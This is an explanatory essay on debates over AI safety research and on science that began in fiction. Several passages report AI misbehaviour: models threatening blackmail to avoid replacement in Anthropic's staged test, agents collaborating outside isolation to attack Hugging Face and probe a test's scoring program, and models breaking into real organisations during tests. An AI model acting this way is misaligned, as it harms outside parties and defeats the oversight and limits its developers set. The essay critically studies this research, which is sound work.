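On 30 May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that they hoped the statement would change this.

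The Center for AI Safety wanted its 2023 statement on extinction risk to avoid ridicule, and it achieved this partly through omission. The one-sentence statement doesn't mention superintelligence or say how AI might kill everyone, and it lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which people already took seriously. People with very different scenarios in mind could therefore sign it, but it gave sceptics no argument to examine. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that we needed the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb. The comparison makes his field look better established than it was, since those scientists had already split uranium atoms in the laboratory.

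The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked the same day whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

### The critics' case

Andrew Ng had dismissed work on the danger as unproductive, but the critics of 2023 said that it did harm. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR, made this case in March, after the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. DAIR (2023) complained that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored the people AI was already hurting, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs. It also argued that such language misplaces responsibility, because people who think of a machine as an agent may blame it instead of its builders. Sarah Myers West similarly complained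 in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training* that hypothetical risks distract from the regulation we need now.

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a paper that DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism (which tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future). Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across all kinds of tasks, to twentieth-century eugenics. They say that the people building AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces their engineering argument that AGI is too undefined for anyone to test properly, unlike a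 system designed for a specific job.

The engineering argument is stronger than the historical one, and many AI safety researchers would agree with it. The history may explain why some people want to build AGI, but it cannot show whether AGI would be dangerous. Similarly, several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, but their statistical methods still work.

Other critics made the comparison with fiction directly. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) objected that Nick Bostrom describes how a superintelligence might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. This is a fair complaint about a story, and it concerns the weakest step in the argument. Grba also saw no reason to think software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's paperclip machine seeks control only as a means of making paperclips.

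Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable number of the papers defined dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness, the trait that sets off Skynet in the Terminator films. This is embarrassing, though perhaps more for the journals than for the field. They searched two databases of indexed journals, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their sample therefore left out many of the arguments that AI safety researchers take most seriously.

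### Whether one worry crowds out another

If speculative risks displace present harms, the effect might appear in what researchers publish. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

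Part of that gap comes from the definitions. Each paper could go into only one category, and the researchers defined ethics research as work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. A paper on racial bias in a chatbot would probably have counted as ethics whoever wrote it. Ethics research could also have been overtaken without being displaced. The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so ethics research may have grown too.

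In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract the public from its present harms, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons. People who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about readers, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings distract legislators and funders, who have limited time and money and must sometimes choose between the two problems.

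In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose abolishing the boundary. They would count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy, and judge each project on its merits. They argue that the present boundary affects who counts as an expert and who gets to advise governments. The proposal is sensible, but the two groups would still disagree about which projects had the most merit.

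The charge that the warnings serve the companies is harder to assess. Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound impressive, and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI a term "central to their marketing efforts". But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and others call the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, told the newspaper that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies". Critics thus accuse the field both of working for the industry and of trying to restrict it, and each accusation may be true of some people.

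### A field outside the universities

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the field produces and spreads its ideas. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and looks at four of its practices: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take advice from one of the community's career services, get a job at an AI company, and read about safety research on the community's forums. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put a great deal of money into this network, which survived his bankruptcy.

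Most fields that sought respectability tried to enter existing institutions. AI safety researchers did some of that, but they also built institutions of their own. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Chandra Wickramasinghe's experience with his own journal shows what they might have lost, since friendly editors are less likely to stop a mistake.

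*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is small and one person coded it, so the true share with such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Even that would be low for a field whose results may inform decisions about whether a system is safe to release.

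### What AI researchers believe

Both sides say that most AI researchers agree with them, and both can cite a survey.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey that invited almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3 per cent of those who answered named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. One respondent wrote that he or she was not worried about HAL or Skynet. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), the team member who did most of the coding calls the result a corrective to media hype.

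It corrects the impression that AI researchers think about little else, but it cannot show how many believe the danger is real. Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance might still worry most about misinformation. The team also counted alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment separately from existential risk. Together the four total up to about 10 per cent, which would put them near the top of a list on which no worry got more than 11 per cent.

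Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people whether they agreed with nine statements. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, which is consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern. Field also found that 63 per cent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", and that the least concerned people knew the least about such ideas. He suggests explaining the concepts better, but people who think a subject is silly seldom read about it, so their lack of concern may have come first.

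Both surveys had low response rates, 10 per cent for Field's and under 8 per cent for the larger one. Field also sent his survey to fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme, who made up most of the safety researchers in his sample.

A third survey, run by AI Impacts in 2023, asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities. According to Field, roughly 40 per cent gave catastrophic outcomes more than a one in ten chance. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Their objection is reasonable, but a question that allows only one worry suits their own view just as well. The 3 per cent and 40 per cent figures are compatible, and we can't tell from either whether AI is dangerous.

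More facts about present systems might not settle the dispute either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about what would happen next and what would cause it, and seldom about the current state of AI.

### Chimpanzees and staged scenarios

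In 2025 AI safety researchers published a series of tests in which models deceived or threatened people. In the best-known test, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Several leading models usually threatened to expose him. The researchers had written the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced.

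In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, published *Lessons from a Chimp*. The paper compares research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, enthusiasts took this as a new compound word, but she might simply have signed "water" and then "bird". Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim in the hope of showing that apes could make sentences, reviewed his videotapes and found that Nim was largely copying his teachers.

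Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in the study of scheming. They wrote that researchers relied on striking anecdotes, described models in terms of beliefs and desires, often ran experiments without control conditions, and had no clear theory of what scheming was. Many of the researchers already believed in the danger. If a prompt tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs, the model may just be following instructions when it cheats. The paper called for better experiments and did not claim that scheming was imaginary.

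This criticism is useful because researchers can test it by removing the instruction about costs, or the threat of replacement, and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Anthropic had already run some controls of this kind. It also found that its model made the threat much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only acting a part, though what a model writes about its own situation is not always reliable. The comparison with apes is also limited, because whether Nim understood grammar had no bearing on safety, whereas an AI that only imitates a blackmailer can still do harm by sending the email.

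### The Hugging Face attack

Until July 2026, all the evidence had been staged. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role four days later. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, both published technical reports in August. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It judged that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

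In the meantime Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

The attack on Hugging Face showed several things that AI safety researchers had predicted. AI systems cooperated on a large scale and harmed a real company outside their test while pursuing something their developers had not asked for. The agents were more like the reward-hacking robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* than like Skynet, and nobody has suggested that they hated the company.

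The attack did not show a superintelligence, or a system with lasting ambitions of its own that could stop people from shutting it down. OpenAI contained the agents once it knew about them, although the attack was over by then. The agents had also been assigned to work on hacking, so they did not start it on their own. Someone who doubted in 2025 that AI could exterminate humanity could reasonably still doubt it, but would find it harder to argue that AI systems will stay within the limits people set for them.

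DAIR's argument about responsibility also still holds. One can accurately describe the attack without mentioning digital minds, by saying that a company ran a dangerous test and failed to contain it. Regulators may find that description more useful. The attack also makes the boundary between present harms and future risks harder to defend, because Hugging Face suffered the sort of harm that people had called hypothetical.

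The theory that the warnings are marketing looks less plausible after the summer, because companies do not usually advertise a product by withholding it. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, according to Reuters, it shelved the public release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Back to stories

While other researchers collected evidence, some of the field's best-known writers returned to fiction. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of an imaginary company that uses AI to automate its own research. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everybody. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, though very few people have most of it. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone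 Dies*, which includes a long story about an AI called Sable that escapes and destroys humanity.

Writing a story forces the writer to decide what happens next, which exposes gaps that are easy to miss in an abstract argument. *AI 2027* was published with its forecasts and the models behind them, which allowed a physicist who blogs as titotal to find serious faults in the equations for how soon AI would automate programming. The authors then revised some of their work. Critics of *The Limits to Growth* were able to test its model in much the same way.

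However, a detailed story can seem much more likely than it is, even to experts like those Philip Tetlock studied. The title of *AI 2027* made this problem worse, because many readers will remember only the year, and Kokotajlo's own median estimate had already slipped to 2028 by the time it appeared.

Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 about people who argued from *The Terminator*, so his critics could fairly ask why he was now using a story himself. He and Soares present Sable's story as one path among many and claim to predict only the ending. They argue that we can be sure a beginner will lose to a chess computer even if we don't know which moves will be played. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier view, since the argument is supposed to work without the story. But it works only if AI would outmatch humanity as the computer outmatches the beginner, and Sable's story can't be evidence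 for this because it assumes it.

Some campaigners are less careful. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an event in Berkeley at which AI safety advocates coached people who make online videos. Drew Spartz told them that his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it got 10 million views. He had found a detail in the research paper to justify the change. He has since moved towards narrative videos about AI takeover, because "telling stories" evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". Summerfield's worry about anecdotes applies more strongly to the viewers of such videos, who are unlikely to read a paper's methods section.

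### Stories in the training data

People who write about dangerous AI might help to produce it, because language models learn by predicting enormous quantities of text, including film plots, forum posts and AI safety papers. If a prompt tells a model that it is an AI and that somebody is about to shut it down, many of the similar passages it learned from are stories in which the AI resists. Astronomers studying Mars had no such problem, because novels about Martians could not affect what they were studying.

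A description alone can change how a model behaves. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements about fictitious chatbots, including that one called Pangolin answers in German, but gave no examples of Pangolin's replies. When asked to respond as Pangolin, a model sometimes answered in German, provided that the training text had stated the fact in many different ways.

In January 2025, Anthropic researchers tested something closer to the real worry by training models on synthetic documents that discussed whether Anthropic's models cheat to earn rewards, without showing how. Models trained on documents that said they cheat did so more often. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the tests, but not all of the milder effects. Later that year Anthropic reported an accidental case, in which an early version of Claude Opus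 4 had learned from published transcripts of an experiment on deceptive AI and sometimes behaved as though it were the AI in the experiment.

The most direct test so far is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, from scratch on text that differed mainly in what it said about AI. They then had each model choose between a safe and an unsafe option in various situations. The model trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe option 45 per cent of the time. Adding many documents about badly behaved AI raised this to about 50 per cent, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9 per cent. Later training to make the models helpful and harmless reduced but did not eliminate these differences.

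Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying out an attack, and larger models may respond differently. But if the result holds, the harm from extra warnings was much smaller than the benefit from good examples, perhaps because ordinary text already contains so many stories about dangerous machines. Developers could then leave the warnings in and add more stories in which the AI behaves well.

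## Scientists who wrote fiction, and research that began in it

Language models may pick up bad behaviour from stories about machines, but stories have also sometimes led people to good research. Popular histories trace several well-known pieces of science to a novel. The scientists often left their own accounts, in which they tend to give the novel a smaller or different part.

### Wells and the chain reaction

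Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* in 1932. In the novel, scientists learn to make elements radioactive in 1933, industry runs on atomic energy, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. Herbert Anderson, a physicist who worked with Szilard, later asked what had prepared Szilard to invent the chain reaction. His simple, "albeit incomplete", answer was that Szilard had read Wells.

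Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, said that the book impressed him but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". He began to think about the subject in September 1933, when he read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed talk of industrial-scale atomic energy as moonshine. While crossing a London street, he realised that if an element's atoms split when they absorbed one neutron and gave off two, the reaction could sustain itself.

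Szilard's idea needed the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered only in 1932, so he could not have got it from Wells. The bombs in Wells's novel contain an invented element that goes on exploding for weeks. In Szilard's chain reaction, if each neutron produces two, the number doubles at every step, and after 80 steps one neutron has become about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard also saw that the lump of material had to be large enough, since too many neutrons would escape from a small one. Wells had taken his physics from the chemist Frederick Soddy, and dedicated the novel to Soddy's popular book about radium.

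Wells did affect what Szilard thought the physics would lead to. When Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, he wanted to keep it secret because he had read Wells. The only way to do so was to give it to the government, so he assigned it to the Admiralty. Szilard gave this account some 25 years later, but the secret patent at least confirms that he was worried about explosions.

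The idea did not impress other physicists much. Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise £2,000 for experiments. Szilard's first candidate, beryllium, had looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium, and Wells's predictions suddenly seemed real to him. After borrowing $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, he and Walter Zinn showed in one afternoon in March 1939 that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits.

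After the first reactor ran in 1942, Szilard told Enrico Fermi that this would go down as a black day in history. In a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics, he said he knew the dangers because he had read Wells, not because he was wise. He later wrote fiction too. In hospital in 1960, he drafted *The Voice of the Dolphins*, a whimsical history of the next 25 years, on a tape recorder he had for dictating his memoirs.

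### A journey to Vega

Carl Sagan's *Contact* had a more direct effect on research. Nautilus' *A Surprising Side of Carl Sagan* reports that it began as a film treatment in 1980 and that Sagan turned it into a novel when the film stalled. *The Image of a Wormhole* recounts that in the manuscript his heroine plunged into a black hole near Earth and emerged an hour later near the star Vega, 26 light-years away. In 1985 Sagan sent a draft to Kip Thorne, a relativity expert at the California Institute of Technology.

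*Stephen Hawking* (White, 2002) says that Sagan wanted some "scientific double-talk" to explain the journey. *Wormholes in spacetime and their use for interstellar travel* (Morris and Thorne, 1988) says that he asked for help making the physics as accurate as possible. The second account is easier to believe, because Sagan added Morris and Thorne's results to the novel when it was already in proof.

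A black hole would not work because nothing that falls in can come out, so the heroine could never get home. The difference in gravity between her head and her feet would also kill her before she reached the edge, unless the hole had more than 10,000 times the mass of the Sun. Thorne and his student Michael Morris looked instead at wormholes, which are shortcuts between distant regions of space. Physicists had known of one kind since 1916, but it opens and closes so fast that not even light can get through.

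Physicists usually start with some kind of matter and calculate how it curves space and time. Morris and Thorne started with what a traveller would want, then calculated what matter would produce it. The wormhole had to allow travel both ways. It could not subject her body to tidal forces stronger than the Earth's gravity, and the trip had to take less than a year, both for her and for the people waiting at home. Their simplest example has the geometry

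ds² = −c²dt² + dl² + (b₀² + l²)(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²)

Here t is time, c is the speed of light, and θ and φ are angles, like latitude and longitude. l is the distance from the throat, the wormhole's narrowest part, and is negative on one side and positive on the other. b₀ is the throat's radius. In ordinary space, a circle drawn at a distance l from a point has a circumference of 2πl, which shrinks to zero as l does. In the wormhole the circumference is 2π√(b₀² + l²), which is never less than 2πb₀. A traveller passing through would find the circles around her shrinking to that size at the throat, then growing again as she came out somewhere else.

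One of the two put this geometry on a final exam in autumn 1985. Most of the students could work out its detailed properties, but very few noticed that it was a wormhole.

### What holds the throat open

Einstein's equations also show what the throat must be made of. The material has to be under an outward tension of

τ₀ = c⁴ / (8πG b₀²)

where G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. If the throat has a radius of three kilometres, this is about the pressure at the centre of the heaviest neutron stars. A wider throat needs less tension, but however wide it is, the tension must exceed the material's own energy density, ρ₀c². No known material comes close. Steel snaps at a few trillionths of its energy density. Morris and Thorne called such material "exotic", and found that somebody moving through it at a speed v would measure an energy density of

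γ²(ρ₀c² − τ₀) + τ₀, where γ² = 1 / (1 − v²/c²)

The bracket is negative, and γ² grows without limit as v approaches the speed of light, so a fast enough traveller would measure less energy than empty space has. If the tension exceeded the energy density by 1 per cent, this would begin at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light.

Don Page, another physicist, pointed out that wormholes of any shape need negative energy. Light rays draw together as they enter a wormhole and spread out as they leave. Ordinary matter only pulls light rays together, so something with negative energy has to push them apart in the throat.

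Sagan's plot had raised the question of whether nature allows enough negative energy. Until the early 1970s, most physicists regarded the rule against negative energy as almost sacred, and several important theorems about black holes depended on that rule. But quantum theory permits exceptions. In *Space and Time Warps*, Hawking (1999) compared energy to money and said that quantum theory allows an overdraft on some accounts if others are in credit. For example, two metal plates close together shut out some fluctuations of empty space, leaving slightly less energy between them than outside. Experimenters have measured the small force that results. Morris and Thorne could not say whether anything similar would work on the scale of a wormhole, and asked other physicists for either an example or a proof that none could exist.

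The question is still unsettled, but it has become much more precise. In the 1990s Lawrence Ford and Thomas Roman derived limits on how much negative energy can exist and for how long. By their calculation, a wormhole a metre wide would have to confine its negative energy to a layer about a millionth as thick as a proton. *Exotic solutions in General Relativity* (2007) describes wormholes that always need some exotic matter, though the total can be arbitrarily small. *Higher-dimensional topologically charged traversable defect wormhole with non-exotic matter* (2024) cites newer designs that supposedly need none. Matt Visser and two colleagues had already objected that such "defect" wormholes do contain exotic matter, hidden at the throat, where their coordinates stop working.

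By Morris and Thorne's own account, Sagan's request started this work, but Thorne was unusually well prepared for it. *Morris-Thorne wormholes with a cosmological constant* notes that he had been a student of John Wheeler, who had studied wormholes too small and short-lived to cross. He had also learned, through Wheeler's exchanges with the Soviet physicist Yakov Zel'dovich, to distrust rules about what matter can do. Morris and Thorne knew of no earlier studies of traversable wormholes, but *From the Flamm-Einstein-Rosen bridge to the modern renaissance of traversable wormholes* (2016) mentions two isolated ones from the 1970s, by Homer Ellis and Kirill Bronnikov, which few people had noticed. The novel gave physicists a reason to care which solutions a person could travel through.

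They still had to be careful how they described the work. Morris and Thorne published in a journal for physics teachers and presented the wormhole as a classroom exercise. A wormhole whose ends move relative to each other could become a time machine. Hawking said that any grant application to study time travel would be dismissed at once, and researchers wrote about "closed time like curves" instead of time travel. Hawking suspected that the laws of physics prevent time travel, but he thought it was a serious question.

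### Spaceguard

Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973) opens with an asteroid destroying much of northern Italy in 2077. Governments then set up Project Spaceguard to watch for more asteroids, and it discovers the alien spacecraft that the rest of the novel is about. In 1992 a group of astronomers working for NASA proposed a real search for dangerous asteroids, called it the Spaceguard Survey, and acknowledged Clarke.

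The search had scientific origins independent of Clarke. The Alvarez team published its evidence about the dinosaurs in 1980, the year that astronomers in Arizona founded Spacewatch, a programme to look for asteroids. Eugene Shoemaker led a NASA workshop on the danger in 1981. If anything persuaded officials before the comet hit Jupiter, it was an argument about risk. Astronomers estimated that an impact big enough to kill a quarter of humanity happens about once in 500,000 years. That gives each person a one in two million chance of dying from such an impact in any year, or about one in 27,000 over a life of 75 years, which was not far from an American's chance of dying in a plane crash.

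Clarke therefore contributed a name and a clear picture of what such a project would do. Using a name from fiction seems to have done no harm, because by 1992 astronomers could point to craters as evidence of impacts, and nobody could say they had got the idea from a novel.

### The ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was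 docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that hardly anybody made this point outside science fiction, and wrote that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

Good gave the idea a definition and an argument, which a story does not need, but no calculation. Most of the paper is about how a brain, or a machine like one, might store and use meanings, and very little of it is about the intelligence explosion. He said that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but whether it does depends on how much each machine improves on the last. If the first improvement is 10 per cent and each later one is half the size of the one before, the machines will go on improving for ever but never get more than about 21 per cent better than the original. If every improvement is 10 per cent, there is no limit. Good had no way of knowing which case was closer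 to the truth, and for decades most AI researchers ignored the question.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote novels, took it up in both roles. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people who have slept through a period of rapid technical progress wake to find that the rest of humanity has disappeared. They never learn for certain what happened. Vinge had found he couldn't write convincingly about minds much greater than his own, and he thought other science-fiction writers were having the same problem.

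In 1993 Vinge presented the idea as a forecast at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the "singularity", because the old ways of predicting would fail beyond it, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and quoted Good at length. He also pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in a similar sense in the 1950s, though people often credit Vinge with it.

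Vinge's forecast gave dates, so it is easier to check than a novel, though the period it covers has not yet ended. But hardware trends could not show that faster computers would be intelligent, so Vinge did not supply what Good's argument lacked either. His term "singularity" caught on first among enthusiasts, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute was named after it. Scientists heard the idea at a NASA symposium, but this did not make it a research subject.

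### *The Black Cloud*

Fred Hoyle used fiction to say things he could not easily say in a journal. In *The Black Cloud* (1957), astronomers discover a cloud of gas heading for the Sun. They estimate when it will arrive by dividing its apparent size by the rate at which it is growing, and Hoyle prints the algebra. The cloud turns out to be alive and much cleverer than people. Politicians behave stupidly, and the hero, a bad-tempered Cambridge astronomer, thinks scientists would govern better.

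The novel contained a real scientific idea, that clouds between the stars might hold complicated molecules. People who knew Hoyle later said that he had tried and failed to publish a paper on the subject. In the late 1960s radio astronomers began to find molecules such as ammonia, water and formaldehyde in these clouds. Hoyle was right about the molecules, but the astronomers showed this with radio spectra, without relying on the novel.

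He also used the cloud in an argument with his colleagues. Hoyle believed that the universe had no beginning, and rejected the theory he had named the Big Bang. When the scientists in the novel ask about the first creature of the cloud's kind, it does not agree that there ever was one, and two of them take this as "one in the eye for the exploding-universe boys". But the cloud's answer only repeats Hoyle's view, so it is not evidence that the universe had no beginning. In 1965 radio astronomers reported a faint glow from the whole sky that the Big Bang explained easily and Hoyle's theory did not.

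None of this seems to have hurt him. He called the book a "frolic" in the preface, and he became a professor at Cambridge the next year. His later claims about life from space, which he presented as science, did damage his reputation.

### Help and hindrance

Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, call science fiction a "double-edged sword" for academic SETI. It adds to the giggle factor by linking serious research with entertainment, but it also attracts people to science, and many new ideas appear in fiction first. They suggest searching the major novels systematically for things astronomers might look for. Their list of possible signs of technology includes wormholes. They class these with the less mature or more controversial proposals but keep them because someone might be able to test them. They do not estimate whether fiction has helped SETI more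 than it has hurt it, which would be hard to do.

Scientists generally seem willing to take a question from fiction once it comes with a calculation or a measurement. Readers of Morris and Thorne could check the tension in the wormhole's throat without caring where the problem came from. Scientists resent fiction more when it has already given the public a picture of the answer, as *The Terminator* did for AI safety, because people then judge the research by how closely it resembles that picture.

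There are exceptions. Szilard failed to raise £2,000 despite his calculations. Drexler's calculations did not stop other scientists from calling molecular manufacturing science fiction, though Colin Milburn argued that nanoscience as a whole was partly science fiction. *AI 2027* included both a story and a model, and critics could check only the model.

These examples also come mostly from cases that turned out well. Wells wrote about time travel, invisibility and a Martian invasion too, and nobody has counted the physicists who read those books and got no research ideas from them.

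## Changing a field's name to gain legitimacy

Most of the fields described so far have changed their names at some point. Researchers may do this for several reasons, although outsiders tend to assume that the motive is respectability. A new name can show that a field now covers more than it did. It can avoid words that make people think of flying saucers or killer robots, or remove an association with a particular film, scandal or failure. It can also hide work from someone who might stop funding it. The names given to NASA's search for alien signals illustrate all of these uses.

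### NASA's search under other names

After Congress refused to fund SETI in 1978, the year of Senator Proxmire's award, NASA paid for it out of a life sciences budget for "exobiology", the study of possible life beyond the Earth. Robert Sheaffer described this in *NASA Flimflams Congress*, an article in Reason magazine, using documents he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The head of exobiology told one of the magazine's editors by telephone that there was "no SETI project", but an organisation chart in NASA's plan, dated August 1980, named him as the SETI programme's scientist. Sheaffer thought NASA could defend the search on technical grounds, and objected to the secrecy.

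The disguise worked for about two years. Budget figures in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015) show that the search got $1.9 million in 1981 and nothing in 1982, after Proxmire found out. Hiding the work strengthened his argument, because he could now say that the agency was defying Congress.

When funding was restored, NASA called its search for extraterrestrial intelligence the Microwave Observing Project. The name was accurate and dull, but congressmen kept joking about aliens. They also nearly tripled the budget, from $4.2 million in 1990 to $11.5 million in 1991, so ridicule did not always determine funding.

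In 1992 NASA's SETI project became the High Resolution Microwave Survey. John Billingham, who had run SETI at NASA's Ames Research Center, writes in the NASA volume that Congress ordered the name change. The historian Stephen Garber, in the next chapter, says that NASA changed the name in response to political pressure. In September 1992 the Christian Science Monitor's *NASA Peers Into Space To Search for Signs Of Other Civilizations* reported that the name SETI was unpopular in Congress. NASA's John Rummel said the team was recasting the programme in "a broader context", which included looking for planets around other stars and for conditions that favour life. NASA also moved the programme from its life sciences division to its solar system exploration division.

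Some of the change was real. The astronomer Jill Tarter said the list of target stars might now include small ones with only giant planets, and that her team was asking radio astronomers how they might use the new equipment. But mostly the same people would look for the same signals.

Representative John Duncan of Tennessee had already persuaded the House to drop SETI from a spending authorisation for 1993. Veggeberg reports in *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* that, according to congressional staff, an unfair attack on SETI was an easy way to get one's name in print. A Senate subcommittee restored the funding. The search was planned to last ten years and cost about $100 million. It began on 12 October 1992, the 500th anniversary of Columbus's landing, with speeches in Puerto Rico and a link to a second ceremony in California.

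NASA had chosen a name that would attract no attention, but then it held a party. KQED suggests that Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada learned of the party from *The New York Times*. Bryan, who had wanted to end SETI, told the head of NASA at a budget hearing that something in the agency's budget "doesn't pass the smell test".

### The vote of September 1993

On 22 September 1993 Bryan offered a last-minute amendment to end the search. He argued that the government had a deficit to reduce and that the same money could build 150 houses in Nevada. He called the search a "great Martian chase", according to The Independent, and complained that it had found no little green men. The complaint was unreasonable because the search had been running for less than a year.

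The argument about the deficit was better in principle, but the sum was tiny. AIP's *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993) puts it at $12.3 million in an $87 billion bill, or about one dollar in 7,000. Three senators spoke passionately for the programme, but the Senate voted to end it, apparently by 77 to 23, though AIP prints the figures the other way round. Congress left NASA $1 million to close it down. By then NASA had spent $57 million on SETI according to Garber's table, or nearly $78 million according to Billingham.

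Ridicule was not the only reason Congress cancelled NASA's SETI programme, and a better name might not have saved it. Garber points out that the programme had few contractors to lobby for it, that NASA had just fought hard to save its space station, and that Senator Bryan refused to meet anyone from SETI. Congress also cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider that autumn, although people did not associate particle physics with aliens.

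But the new name did not hide what the program was. AIP told its readers that the Senate had cut "the SETI program" and then gave the current title. The move to another division did not make the search much more respectable either, since some of the planetary scientists there feared that SETI would damage their reputations.

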